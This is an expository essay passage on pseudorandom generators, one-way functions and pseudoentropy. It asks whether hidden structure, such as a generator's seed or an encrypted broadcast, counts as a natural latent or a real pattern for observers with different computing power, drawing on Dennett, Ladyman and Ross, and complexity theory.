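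The first 256 bits are perfectly random, because f only reshuffles the strings. The bits before the last one completely determine it, because f(s) determines s. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who could efficiently guess the last bit noticeably better than chance could also invert f.

To see why, suppose first that somebody could always predict the parity correctly. They could set r to a string with a single 1 in position j, and the parity would be the j-th bit of s. If they are right only 80% of the time for random r, they can predict the parity for a random r and again with the j-th bit of r flipped. Each prediction is wrong at most 20% of the time, so both are right at least 60% of the time, and then their difference is the j-th bit of s. A majority vote over many choices of r almost certainly gives the correct bit. Goldreich and Levin found a cleverer scheme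 that works for any success rate noticeably above one half.

The 257 bits have only 256 bits of entropy but look as if they had 257, so their pseudoentropy is higher than their entropy. A distribution has pseudoentropy of at least k if it is computationally indistinguishable from some distribution whose entropy is at least k. If a generator turns 128-bit seeds into 768-bit outputs, its output has at most 128 bits of entropy but 768 bits of pseudoentropy.

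Ciphertext can also have much more pseudoentropy than entropy. Suppose Ann encrypts 1,000 characters of English by flipping bits according to a pseudorandom generator's output. The message has about 1,200 bits of entropy and the key has 128, so the ciphertext has at most about 1,328. Its pseudoentropy is 8,000 bits, the maximum for its length.

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1999) showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, using pseudoentropy as the central idea. The construction is difficult because a one-way function f may send many inputs to the same output. Then, for a random input s, f(s) has less entropy than s and may not look random.

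If every output has about the same number of inputs, say 2ᵏ, the repair is fairly direct. Knowing f(s) leaves k bits of uncertainty about s. A hash function, which scrambles and shortens a string, can compress s to slightly fewer than k bits that are almost perfectly random even to someone who knows f(s). A second hash function extracts nearly all the randomness in f(s). The two hashes together contain nearly all the randomness in s, and adding a few of Goldreich and Levin's hard-to-guess bits makes the output longer than the input.

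For an arbitrary one-way function, the number of inputs that map to each output varies, and there may be no efficient way to compute it. Håstad and his colleagues first build a distribution whose pseudoentropy is slightly larger than its entropy. They then take many independent samples, so the gaps add up and the fluctuations average out. Hashing the result gives a string that looks uniform and is longer than the random input.

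The converse is easier to prove. A generator is a one-way function, because anyone who could efficiently recover seeds from its outputs could also tell those outputs from random strings, almost none of which have a seed. So pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Encryption with a shared key shorter than the messages also requires one-way functions, and a generator built from one is enough to build such a scheme.

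### Whether one-way functions exist

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient procedure can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success on random inputs. Nobody has proved that such a function exists. Multiplication is one candidate. In an example from Quanta Magazine, multiplying 6,547 by 7,079 to get 46,346,213 takes a minute with pencil and paper, but recovering the two primes from the product takes far longer. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

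A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ, settling the best-known open question in computer science. If P equalled NP, any problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, and inverting an easy function is such a problem. But proving that P and NP differ would not prove that one-way functions exist. Hard problems might be rare, or they might be common but people might be unable to produce one together with its answer, which a one-way function would let them do. Russell Impagliazzo called the second possibility Pessiland, one of five possible worlds he described in 1995. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, confirm that we still don't know which of them we live in.

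Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect the existence of one-way functions to the difficulty of finding structure. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints an n-bit string x within t(n) steps, where t is a polynomial slightly larger than n. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient procedure gets Kᵗ(x) wrong for at least a 1/p(n) fraction of the n-bit strings.

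The word "mildly" is important because a constant answer already does well. For strings of 1,024 bits, a procedure that always outputs 1,024 is off by more than about 20 bits for at most one string in a million, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them. The hard part is doing slightly better than this, and Liu and Pass show that even a slightly better approximation would break every one-way function.

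The first half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ. The function takes a length and a program, keeps only that many bits of the program, runs them for t steps, and returns the length and the output. Anyone who could invert this function could find Kᵗ(z) for a typical string z by trying to invert at every length and taking the smallest length that works. So if Kᵗ is mildly hard, the function must be hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard technique turns it into a fully one-way function.

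For the second half, suppose that one-way functions exist, which implies that generators exist too. A procedure that always computed Kᵗ correctly would tell a generator's output from a random string, because the output has a short and fast program and a random string almost certainly doesn't. But an ordinary generator's outputs are a tiny share of all strings, so a procedure that is only usually correct might fail on exactly those. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are a large enough share of all strings that a procedure with a small error rate cannot be wrong about most of them.

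Later work has widened the equivalence. *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2023) uses a version of the measure in which the program may also read random bits. For this version, hardness on the strings from any efficient source is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam proved a related equivalence for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when good approximations of this complexity are hard to find on average for some efficient source.

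### What observers could do without them

If there are no one-way functions, bounded observers can find short programs, and Impagliazzo and Levin argued in 1990 that they could also extrapolate. Suppose an efficient program prints a string using random coin tosses. To extrapolate, an observer who sees the string must return coin tosses that could have produced it, chosen with the right probabilities. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states this formally, requiring the string paired with the observer's tosses to be almost indistinguishable from the string paired with the true ones, even with unlimited computation. This is possible, at least for infinitely many input lengths, exactly when one-way functions don't exist. An observer who has seen the beginning of a sequence can then predict a plausible continuation by finding coin tosses that fit it and running the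 program with them.

Impagliazzo and Levin gave few details, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked out what follows. They consider a source with a hidden starting state of s bits, which may change as the source produces data. Their illustration is a conversation between two people who share a secret, while an eavesdropper tries to imitate one of them. They prove that an efficient learner can do this for every unknown source of the kind if and only if one-way functions don't exist (in a slightly weakened sense). The learner needs a number of observations on the order of

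s/(ε²δ),

where ε is the allowed error in its predictions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With s = 128 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 128,000, up to a constant factor. An earlier method of Naor and Rothblum would need on the order of 128 million and would also have to know the program that produced the data.

In such a world, an observer who watched the second box print could soon predict its output almost as well as the best possible reasoner, without knowing the seed or which generator was inside. The procedure would be efficient only in the sense of taking polynomial time, so it could be too slow to use. But in theory, the gap between ideal and bounded observers, on which the second box depends, would disappear for any data that an efficient process produced.

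Hirahara and Nanashima call Pessiland a "wonderland for machine learning" for this reason. Hard problems remain hard there and secrets aren't safe, but it is a good world for finding patterns. Most cryptographers believe we don't live in Pessiland, chiefly because many people have tried and failed to break the leading candidates for one-way functions.

### Hidden from whom

Even if one-way functions exist, whether a given printout's structure stays hidden can depend on the observer's type of computer. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors large numbers efficiently, so an observer with a large enough quantum computer could break a generator whose security rests on factoring. The same algorithm breaks generators that rely on discrete logarithms, such as Blum and Micali's original one. Researchers know of no comparable attack on generators that rely on lattice problems, which roughly involve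 finding the shortest step between points of a grid in hundreds of dimensions. For generators without such special structure, the best general quantum attack searches 2¹²⁸ seeds in about 2⁶⁴ steps, and a longer seed easily offsets this speedup.

The equivalences have quantum versions too. By a lemma in *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026), if quantum computers can break every one-way function, then a quantum computer can extrapolate the output of any efficient classical source, at least for infinitely many input lengths. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that if one-way puzzles exist, no efficient quantum learner can handle all data made up of quantum states. A quantum computer can produce a one-way puzzle together with its answer, but no quantum computer can efficiently find an answer from the puzzle alone. As far as anyone knows, such puzzles could exist even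 if one-way functions don't.

Whether an observer can find the structure also depends on their computing power. DES had 56-bit keys, and its ciphertext looked like noise to most people who intercepted it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. About eight characters of English are enough to determine the key, and the designers had enough computing power to use that fact without discovering any new pattern in the ciphertext.

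Whether structure is hidden depends most on what the observer has been told, since anyone who holds the seed or the key can find it. Public-key encryption separates the knowledge needed to encrypt from the knowledge needed to decrypt. Ben publishes a procedure that lets anyone encrypt messages to him, but keeps the decryption key secret. A stranger can then produce as many ciphertexts as they like, knowing the message in each, and still be unable to read one that someone else made.

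*On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) makes the role of this knowledge precise with a learning problem. A program produces labeled examples, such as strings paired with some hidden function of them, and the learner must predict the label of a new example. If the learner sees only the examples, the problem is hard exactly when one-way functions exist. If the learner can also read the program's code, the problem is hard exactly when public-key encryption exists. Both results concern programs that are not too deeply hidden, in a technical sense.

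Nobody knows whether the existence of one-way functions implies the existence of public-key encryption. If one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't, bounded observers could detect some structure only by reading the code that produced the data.

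## Computing the summary for different observers

We split the second box's printout, 768 bits generated from a 128-bit seed, into three 256-bit blocks, X₁, X₂ and X₃. Whether these blocks have a natural latent depends on the probabilities an observer assigns to the possible printouts, and observers with different computing power will not all assign the same ones.

### The seed as a natural latent

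To calculate with the generator, treat it as a random function, as though its designer had drawn a random 768-bit string for every seed and stored them all in an enormous table. Suppose an observer sees only X₁. The right seed fits it. Each of the other seeds fits by accident with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the expected number of wrong seeds that fit is about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. In the very rare case where one wrong seed does fit, the observer has two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If S is the seed, then on average

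H(S | X₁) ≈ 2⁻¹²⁸ bits.

The same holds for X₂ and X₃. This quantity, the redundancy error, is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ bits, compared with 0.058 bits for the median of Carol's coin tosses.

The mediation error is exactly zero, because all three blocks are constants given the seed, and constants are independent of one another. The seed therefore meets the conditions for a natural latent almost perfectly. Each block has 128 bits of entropy, and any two blocks together also have 128 bits, so the mutual information between two blocks is 128 + 128 − 128 = 128 bits, which is all the entropy either block has.

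However, the conditions identify a latent only up to relabelling, so they do not distinguish the 128-bit seed from the 768-bit printout it summarises. X₁ is also a natural latent for the three blocks, because X₂ or X₃ alone determines the seed and the seed determines X₁. The whole printout is one too, because each block determines it and the blocks are constant once it is known.

### Shorter blocks

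The result depends on the block length. If we cut the same printout into twelve 64-bit blocks, about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻⁶⁴ = 2⁶⁴ seeds fit any one block, so an observer who has seen a single block still has 64 bits of uncertainty about the seed. The table gives the figures for several block lengths, again treating the generator as a random function.

| Block length | Expected number of wrong seeds that fit one block | Uncertainty about the seed after one block | Information shared by two blocks |
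|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 2⁻¹²⁸ | almost 0 bits | 128 bits |
| 128 bits | 1 | 0.8 bits | 126 bits |
| 96 bits | 2³² | 32 bits | 64 bits |
| 64 bits | 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 32 bits | 2⁹⁶ | 96 bits | almost 0 bits |

The seed determines every block, so it mediates perfectly in every row, and only redundancy fails. By the inequality behind the translation theorem, with a constant as the mediator, any variable that two 64-bit blocks each determine exactly has at most as much entropy as the blocks' mutual information, which is 0.8 bits. So the single blocks have no sizeable natural latent.

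The structure is still there, because three 64-bit blocks together contain 192 bits, which almost always identify the seed and therefore the other nine blocks. An observer who tested the blocks two at a time would find almost none of it, even with unlimited computing power. If the same observer put the twelve blocks into three groups of four, they would find all the redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell recommended a few large chunks for the biased die for a similar reason, but there the redundancy decreases gradually as the chunks shrink, because even ten rolls give a rough idea of the die's bias, whereas ten bits of a printout give no idea of the rest.

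### An observer with unlimited time

Three imaginary people watch the box. Dora has unlimited computing time, while Emil and Fay are bounded observers. Dora and Fay know which generator is in the box, but Emil does not.

Dora gives a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ to each of the 2¹²⁸ strings the generator can print, and zero to all others. When X₁ appears, she runs the generator on every seed, keeps the one that produces X₁, and writes down X₂ and X₃ before the box prints them. The calculation above uses her model, so the seed is her natural latent. If another observer shares her predictive distribution and has a latent that fully explains how the blocks are related, then by the translation theorem that latent determines the seed.

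### An observer who expects coin tosses

Emil has studied thousands of printouts, each from a fresh seed, and found no pattern, so he gives every 768-bit string the same probability, 2⁻⁷⁶⁸. In his model the blocks are independent, so a constant is enough to mediate between them. Every redundant variable must then be a function of that constant, and therefore constant itself, so his only natural latent is the trivial one. Allowing for small errors changes little. If each block determined a variable to within 0.01 bits in his model, the variable could have at most 0.02 bits of entropy.

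An observer with limited computation can model pseudorandom output as random for most practical purposes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which builds a theory of information for such observers, gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that splits a list around a randomly chosen item, then repeats the process on each piece. If pseudorandom generators exist, quicksort must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom choices as with truly random ones. Otherwise, someone could distinguish the generator from coin tosses by timing the sort.

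Emil could not correct his model by measuring the mutual information between blocks, either. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a box that draws a separate 128-bit seed for each block. Its blocks share no information, while those of the original box share 128 bits. But the printouts of both boxes are computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses, and therefore from each other. An efficient procedure that reliably estimated 128 bits from one box's printouts and zero from the other's would break the generator. So a bounded observer may be unable to estimate mutual information even roughly.

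An observer who gives a string the probability p can encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits, so Dora needs 128 bits for each printout and Emil needs 768. The 640-bit gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Emil's distribution from the true one, and by this measure his model is extremely wrong. Fortnow gives the general rule that the divergence is the length of the output minus the length of the seed.

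### Why no efficient model does better

It would be natural to suppose that Emil could close some of that gap with a better model, say one that needed 700 bits per printout. Fortnow's theorem, published in April 2026, rules this out. Let D be the distribution of a generator's n-bit output and U the uniform distribution. Let μ be any model whose probabilities an observer can compute efficiently, and suppose it gives every string a probability of at least 2^(−nᵏ) for some fixed k. If

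D_KL(D ‖ μ) ≤ D_KL(D ‖ U),

so that μ fits the generator at least as well as the uniform model does, then D_KL(U ‖ μ) is negligible. In other words, μ is itself almost exactly uniform.

The proof turns the model into a test. Let

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n,

which is the number of extra bits the model needs to encode x, compared with simply writing x out. If x comes from the generator, the average of f(x) is zero or less, because we assumed that μ does at least as well as the uniform model there. If x is a random string, the average is D_KL(U ‖ μ), which is never negative because no code can shorten random strings on average. But anyone can compute f efficiently. If its two averages differed noticeably, an observer could use f to tell the generator's output from random strings. So the averages must nearly agree, and since one is at most zero and the other at least zero, both must be close to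 zero.

Suppose a model needs 767 bits on average for the generator's printouts, a saving of one bit, and never more than 10,000 bits for any string. A test that accepts each string x with probability log₂(1/μ(x))/10,000 would accept random strings at least 0.0768 of the time and the generator's output 0.0767 of the time. Its advantage would be at least one in ten thousand, which is a severe weakness in a generator. If no feasible test has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, such a model can save at most 10,000 × 2⁻⁶⁰ bits, or about 10⁻¹⁴ bits, while Dora saves 640.

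The minimum probability keeps f from becoming enormous on a few strings, which would prevent its use as a test. Fortnow argues that neural networks that predict text meet this requirement because the last step of their calculation never gives any output a probability of exactly zero. He also shows that without the minimum, μ must still be statistically close to uniform, meaning that no event can have noticeably different probabilities under the two distributions. This is because mixing a tiny share of the uniform distribution into μ supplies the missing minimum and loses at most about 2⁻ⁿ bits.

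In his blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow compares the learner's position with how people ordinarily treat a coin flip. They call it random because the physics that decides which side lands up is too complicated to work out.

The theorem still allows a learner to use whatever structure it can find. The blog post *Paper Review* proves a more general version: if some efficiently computable distribution ν is computationally indistinguishable from the source, then any efficient model that fits the source at least as well as ν must be very close to ν. Suppose a box picks one of two coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 10% chance, and then uses a pseudorandom generator to simulate 768 tosses of it. Here ν is the distribution for real tosses of a randomly chosen coin, and encoding the tosses with ν takes about 361 bits on average.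 The best efficient model therefore learns that there are two coins and treats the tosses as random. Emil can identify the coin with near certainty from any block of 256 tosses, and the blocks are independent in his model once he knows the coin, so the coin is his natural latent, with one bit of entropy. Dora's natural latent is the coin together with the seed.

### An observer who knows the generator

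Fay's model draws a random seed and runs the generator on it. Unlike Emil's, it is exactly right, so she can use it to print as many examples as she likes from the same distribution as the box's output. The seed is a latent in her model, and by Dora's calculation it satisfies both conditions. But when the box prints X₁, Fay has no feasible way to find out which seed produced it.

Fay cannot even compute the probability of a given printout, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ if some seed produces it and zero otherwise. *Paper Review* shows why she can't tell which. If an efficient procedure could compute these probabilities, a test could accept every string whose probability was above zero. It would accept all of the generator's output and at most one random string in 2⁶⁴⁰. So Fay can sample from the right distribution but cannot evaluate it. She also cannot condition it on the X₁ she has seen, which would mean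 sampling only from printouts that begin with X₁. If she could, she would get the true X₂ almost every time, since only one seed fits.

When Fay bets on X₂, her best odds are therefore the same as Emil's, which treat every bit as a fair coin. It is unclear which predictive distribution to call hers. If it is the one her model defines, she agrees with Dora, and the seed is a natural latent. If it is the one she can compute and act on, she agrees with Emil, and there is only the trivial latent. The theorems about natural latents assume an ideal Bayesian, for whom these two distributions are the same.

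Fay's knowledge is still useful. Given a seed, she can check in a fraction of a second whether it produces the printout. If somebody leaks 100 of the seed's 128 bits, she can find the rest within minutes by trying all 2²⁸ (about 270 million) possibilities. Emil would not know how to use the same 100 bits.

Her situation is asymmetric in a way that information theory does not allow. Mutual information is symmetric, so X₁ contains exactly as much information about the seed as the seed does about X₁. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar property, called symmetry of information. Up to a small error, describing the seed and then the block takes as many bits as describing the block and then the seed. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this property does not hold in general for programs with a time limit, and it fails for the generator. Describing the seed takes 128 bits, and the block then adds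 almost nothing, because a short program computes it from the seed. In the other order, the total is nearly 256 bits. The block takes about 128, since the shortest fast program for it contains the seed, and describing the seed to someone who has only the block takes nearly another 128. If a fast 30-bit program could compute the seed from the block, an attacker could find that program by trying about a billion candidates.

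### Probabilities for facts that follow from what one knows

Once Fay has seen X₁, her uncertainty about X₂ is logical uncertainty, because X₁ and the generator's code almost certainly determine X₂ and she lacks only the time to compute it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies reasoners in this position, such as someone who hasn't worked out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

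Standard probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement about the digits of π, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of each of those statements as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues replace this ideal with a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's current probability. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard.

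They then asked what prices such a market would set for statements that look random. Let the n-th statement be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could calculate the digit in time. They call a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p of them are true, both in the whole sequence and in every subsequence that an efficient rule based on the market's prices could select. The price of the n-th statement on day n then approaches p as n grows. If the far digits of π are unpredictable in this way, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents long before anybody can check the digit.

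To see roughly why, suppose the price kept falling to 5 cents and a trader bought a share each time. The purchases would form a subsequence selected by an efficient rule, so a tenth of the shares would pay $1. The trader would spend 5 cents a share and get back 10 cents on average, so their profit would grow without limit.

Logical induction thus gives Emil's answer a justification that doesn't depend on his ignorance of the generator. Even a reasoner who knows exactly which computation produced some data should treat the data as random if no efficient strategy can exploit it. The result does not apply to a single fixed 128-bit seed. If one such seed produced an endless stream, a logical inductor would eventually predict every bit, because one of the possible traders has that seed written into its program. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long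 run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that their algorithm is impractical.

### A secret that never changes

Fortnow raises a related puzzle at the end of his paper. Suppose a box picks one 128-bit key at the factory and keeps it forever, unlike a generator that gets a fresh seed for every printout. The box then prints pairs, each consisting of a random 128-bit string and its encryption under the key. Each pair is 256 bits long but has only 128 bits of entropy for someone who knows the key.

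For these pairs, an efficient model with the key built in does much better than the uniform model. It decrypts the ciphertext and checks whether the result matches the other half, and it needs 128 bits per pair instead of 256. This is compatible with Fortnow's theorem, which allows tests to use advice prepared beforehand. The key can serve as that advice, and a test that has it can distinguish the pairs from random ones. But a learner who worked out this model from examples would have broken the cipher. Fortnow concludes that efficient learning cannot in general find the best efficient model, even when one exists.

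Both boxes look like noise to Emil. With fresh seeds, no efficient model predicts better than his, however much computation went into preparing it. With a fixed key, a far better model exists and would fit easily on his computer, but he has no feasible way to find it. Someone from the factory could let him predict as well as Dora by telling him the 128-bit key.

### An encrypted broadcast

In their interview, Wentworth and Filan discussed a house with a directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons*. Wentworth said that the cone of air in front of the antenna would share the information in the episode, much as the parts of a gear share a rotation speed, and that the air elsewhere would not. The episode is then a natural summary of that cone of air. Now suppose the house encrypts the signal.

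Every patch of air in the cone still carries the same signal, now as ciphertext. Two people can record it a mile apart and check that their recordings match without having the key. So the ciphertext meets both conditions for Emil as well as Dora. Emil can still find the edges of the cone. But at five million bits a second, a 22-minute cartoon comes to 6.6 billion bits, and he knows no shorter description of them than the bits themselves. For Dora, the ciphertext determines the key and the cartoon, and these determine the ciphertext, so the same natural latent includes the cartoon.

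The outcome changes if the parts are successive minutes of the broadcast. Without encryption, one minute shares much with the next, such as the characters' faces and voices, and a viewer can learn these from either. With encryption, Dora still finds all of this, along with the key, while Emil finds what look to him like two unrelated stretches of noise.

The house could also send the same episode to three neighbours in three beams, each encrypted with an independent key. This case is the closest to the box with the seed. Given the episode, each signal depends only on its own key, so the signals are independent and mediation holds exactly. Each signal also determines the episode, because even if the beams carried only 1,000 characters of the script, the expected number of wrong keys that produced readable English would be about 2^(128 − 6,800), or 2⁻⁶⁶⁷². The script is therefore a natural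 latent of the three beams, and a more familiar one than a seed. A bounded observer without a key, though, could not detect anything the beams have in common.

A neighbour who holds one key can read the script, and so knows the value of the natural latent. Reading the script would reduce Dora's uncertainty about another neighbour's signal from about 1,328 bits to the 128 bits of its key. But it doesn't help the neighbour predict the other two signals, which still look like 8,000 coin tosses each.

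## Deciding whether structure that no one can find is real

The three encrypted beams carry the same script, though no neighbour without a key could detect it. Whether the script is a real feature of the signals depends on what makes a pattern real. Philosophers have argued about this since Daniel Dennett took it up in *Real Patterns* (1991) to settle whether beliefs are real. People predict one another remarkably well by talking about beliefs and desires, but some philosophers doubt that anything in the brain corresponds to a belief. Dennett proposed that beliefs are patterns in what people do, so we need to ask when a pattern is real.

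### A description shorter than the data

His first example is a set of six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all six, starting from five black squares in a row and adding different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot of a picture takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it takes fewer bits to describe the squares and then list the exceptions. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that this saves nothing, and nobody could tell by looking that the program had started from squares.

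Under Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He added the last clause because observers differ. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, human readers would no longer see the squares the dots had formed, but a creature with other senses might still notice them, and he wanted to say that the squares had been there all along.

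By this test the seed is real, given enough data. Suppose the generator's code takes 5,000 bits. The code and a 128-bit seed describe a million-bit printout in 5,128 bits, about half a per cent of its length. For a single 768-bit printout, the code and seed are longer than the printout itself. But the code has to be sent only once, so ten thousand such printouts, each from a fresh seed, take about 1.3 million bits instead of 7.7 million. Dennett accepted this consequence, remarking in a footnote that the "random number generator" in his computer is misnamed because anyone with its description can reproduce the whole series.

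He also considered the trick of calling one picture "F" and sending only the letter. He answered that a description must belong to a system that can handle any picture, and a system with a name for every possible picture needs names of 900 bits. The seed meets this requirement. If sender and receiver both have the generator, they can agree that the first bit of each message indicates whether a seed or a plain listing follows. The box's printouts then take 129 bits each, and every other 768-bit string takes 769.

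Dennett thought the phrase "indiscernible pattern" sounded self-contradictory, since a pattern is by definition something an observer might recognise. He offered the length test as a precise version of being discernible in principle. In his examples, the patterns that pass this test can also be discerned in practice. A pattern produced with a one-way function can pass the test even though Fay cannot discern it, because Fay can check a proposed seed but cannot find one. Dennett's noisiest picture may be a small example, since its noise was pseudorandom and the program and its starting number would reproduce every stray dot.

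### Betting on the pattern

Dennett gives prediction a second role, which supports the opposite conclusion. Jones and Brown study the same dots and bet on the next one. Jones sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise, while Brown has found a rule behind some of the noise, which makes his predictions better but harder to calculate. If both patterns are real, both men will get rich, and Jones defends his with "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." Dennett says people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them.

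Emil and Fay will both break even if they bet on the second block at fair odds, while someone at the factory who knows the seed will win 256 bets in a row. The seed passes the betting test if it is enough that anyone who used the pattern would profit, but fails if observers must be able to find the pattern for themselves. Dennett doesn't separate these two versions of the test. He compares an observer searching for the right interpretation to a cryptographer with a new piece of ciphertext, who may find the pattern with enough luck or cleverness. As far as anyone knows, cleverness doesn't help against a good modern cipher, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is negligible.

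Emil does have a good model of the statistics of many signals. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's review of a collection of Dennett's essays, notes that Dennett's test concerns a single signal, and that reproducing the statistics of many signals is easier, since a program can imitate coin tosses by tossing coins. Emil's program would imitate them this way, but it would not win him any money.

### A point of view that somebody could occupy

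James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea to all of science in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman says that to be is to be a real pattern, meaning something indispensable to the generalisations that let us predict and explain the world. The book's definition has two parts, and *Real patterns and indispensability* (Suñé and Martínez, 2021) analyses them term by term. First, the pattern must be projectible, meaning that someone can use it to calculate cases they haven't observed. Second, it must encode some data with less logical depth than a plain listing, and no other real pattern of lower depth may suffice in its place. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps that its shortest program takes to print it.

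The seed meets the second condition. It is 128 coin tosses, so its shortest program just copies them out, whereas the shortest program for a long printout has to run the generator. No simpler pattern determines the whole printout. Logical depth counts the computing steps from the description to the data, but the seed is hard to find because of the steps needed to get from the data back to the description.

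The first condition, from Ladyman and Ross, is that the pattern be projectible from a perspective that, according to physics, "could be physically occupied" (quoted in McAllister 2026, *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*). Ladyman explains that theories are for agents inside the world, who need channels of information to the system they study and internal states to compute with. This rules out Dora, whose computing time is unlimited, but not the person at the factory, who got the seed through an ordinary channel and can compute the next block in a fraction of a second. So the seed is real if someone holds it, and probably even if nobody does, as long as someone could read it from the box's memory.

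Ladyman adds that scientists accept that an object exists when different kinds of evidence point to it. The last doubters accepted atoms when several independent ways of counting them agreed. The seed also meets this standard while it is in memory, since an engineer can read it from the chip and check it against the printout.

### The destroyed key

Now suppose the box erases its seed and nobody has kept a copy. A box that is still printing can't erase everything, because it needs some stored state to compute the next bits. The generator that prints one bit and keeps 128 each round can erase its old states, but anyone who read the current one could predict the rest of the output. The difficult case is therefore a finished printout, with the first block on the table, the other two in sealed envelopes, and the memory blank. Could any physically possible observer still predict the other two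 blocks from the first?

On a generous reading, there is a physically possible point of view from which the structure can be seen. Physics allows a computer that happens to contain the right 128 bits, and its owner could confirm them by reproducing the first block and then announce what is in the envelopes. But another computer might happen to contain the contents of two envelopes filled by tossing coins, so coin tosses would count as predictable too. Ladyman and Ross tried to rule this out by requiring a pattern to project many unobserved cases, which a computer with one stored answer can't do. Suñé and Martínez reply that many stored answers are equivalent to one long stored answer, and require instead that the program doing the projecting be very short. This separates the two computers, because the first has to contain only 128 correct bits by chance to predict 512, while the second has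 to contain all 512. But then only the length of the description matters, and the physically possible point of view adds nothing to Dennett's test.

A stricter reading counts only points of view that someone could reach with the evidence and computers that exist. On this reading, the seed stopped being real when the memory went blank, although the bits on the paper did not change. If a backup turned up, the seed would have been real all along, even though nobody had a reason to think so. The same would be true if someone found a fast method for inverting the generator. Whether a destroyed seed is real therefore depends on whether the generator is secure, which nobody has proved.

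One could also say that the seed is real because somebody could have copied it in time. The seed then stays real permanently, but its reality rests on an opportunity that has passed. Physics doesn't settle which reading is right, since it leaves open how far an observer may depart from the actual situation and still count as possible. McAllister objects to the same clause for a different reason. He thinks we shouldn't rely on current physics to decide which patterns correspond to structures in the world, because current physics already contains an answer.

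### Is compression too cheap?

If the seed counts as real only because it compresses the data, the case for its reality depends on whether compression is a good test. The test is easy to pass. Suñé and Martínez point out that anyone can write a random string twice and call the result a dataset, and the string then counts as a real pattern in it. They answer that the dataset must come from actual empirical research, but admit that what this means still has to be worked out. Their answer doesn't exclude the seed, because much of the data sent around the world is ciphertext, which wasn't invented for a philosophical argument.

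They also show that Ladyman and Ross's definition, which they restate in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, counts patterns with useless padding as real. In their example, 600 megabytes of random data appear twice in a row. Under the definition, the first 200 megabytes are a real pattern, as they should be, but so are the same 200 megabytes followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Likewise, the seed with 4,000 random bits added to the end would count as a real pattern in the million-bit printout. To fix this, they discard any pattern that would not shorten the description of the data further once a simpler pattern is used.

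The repair bears on a problem that natural latents left open, since their conditions don't distinguish the seed from the printout it summarises. If the generator is built into the programming language, the shortest program for the printout is the seed plus an instruction to run the generator, so the seed is simpler only by the length of that instruction. In a language that ran the generator on every input unless told otherwise, the printout would be simpler. Suñé and Martínez reply to such worries that changing the language alters complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. For a million-bit printout, the claim that a short description exists therefore survives a change of language. The preference for the seed over the printout rests on only a handful of bits, so a change of language can reverse it.

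McAllister objects that whether a pattern allows compression depends on the noise accompanying it, which has nothing to do with whether the pattern has a cause in the world. For example, suppose a faulty printer flips 20% of the 768 bits in the box. Recording which bits are wrong takes about 554 bits, so with the 128-bit seed the description comes to 682 bits, still a saving (leaving out the generator's code). If the printer flips 30%, the corrections take 677 bits and the total is 805, which is longer than the printout. The seed produced the printout in both cases, but the pattern passes the compression test only in the first.

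This is less damaging than it looks, because the test fails when there is too little evidence to identify the seed. At 30% noise, billions of wrong seeds would fit the printout about as well as the right one, so even Dora couldn't tell which seed the box had used. A million bits from the same faulty printer would be enough evidence, and the seed would then save more than 100,000 bits.

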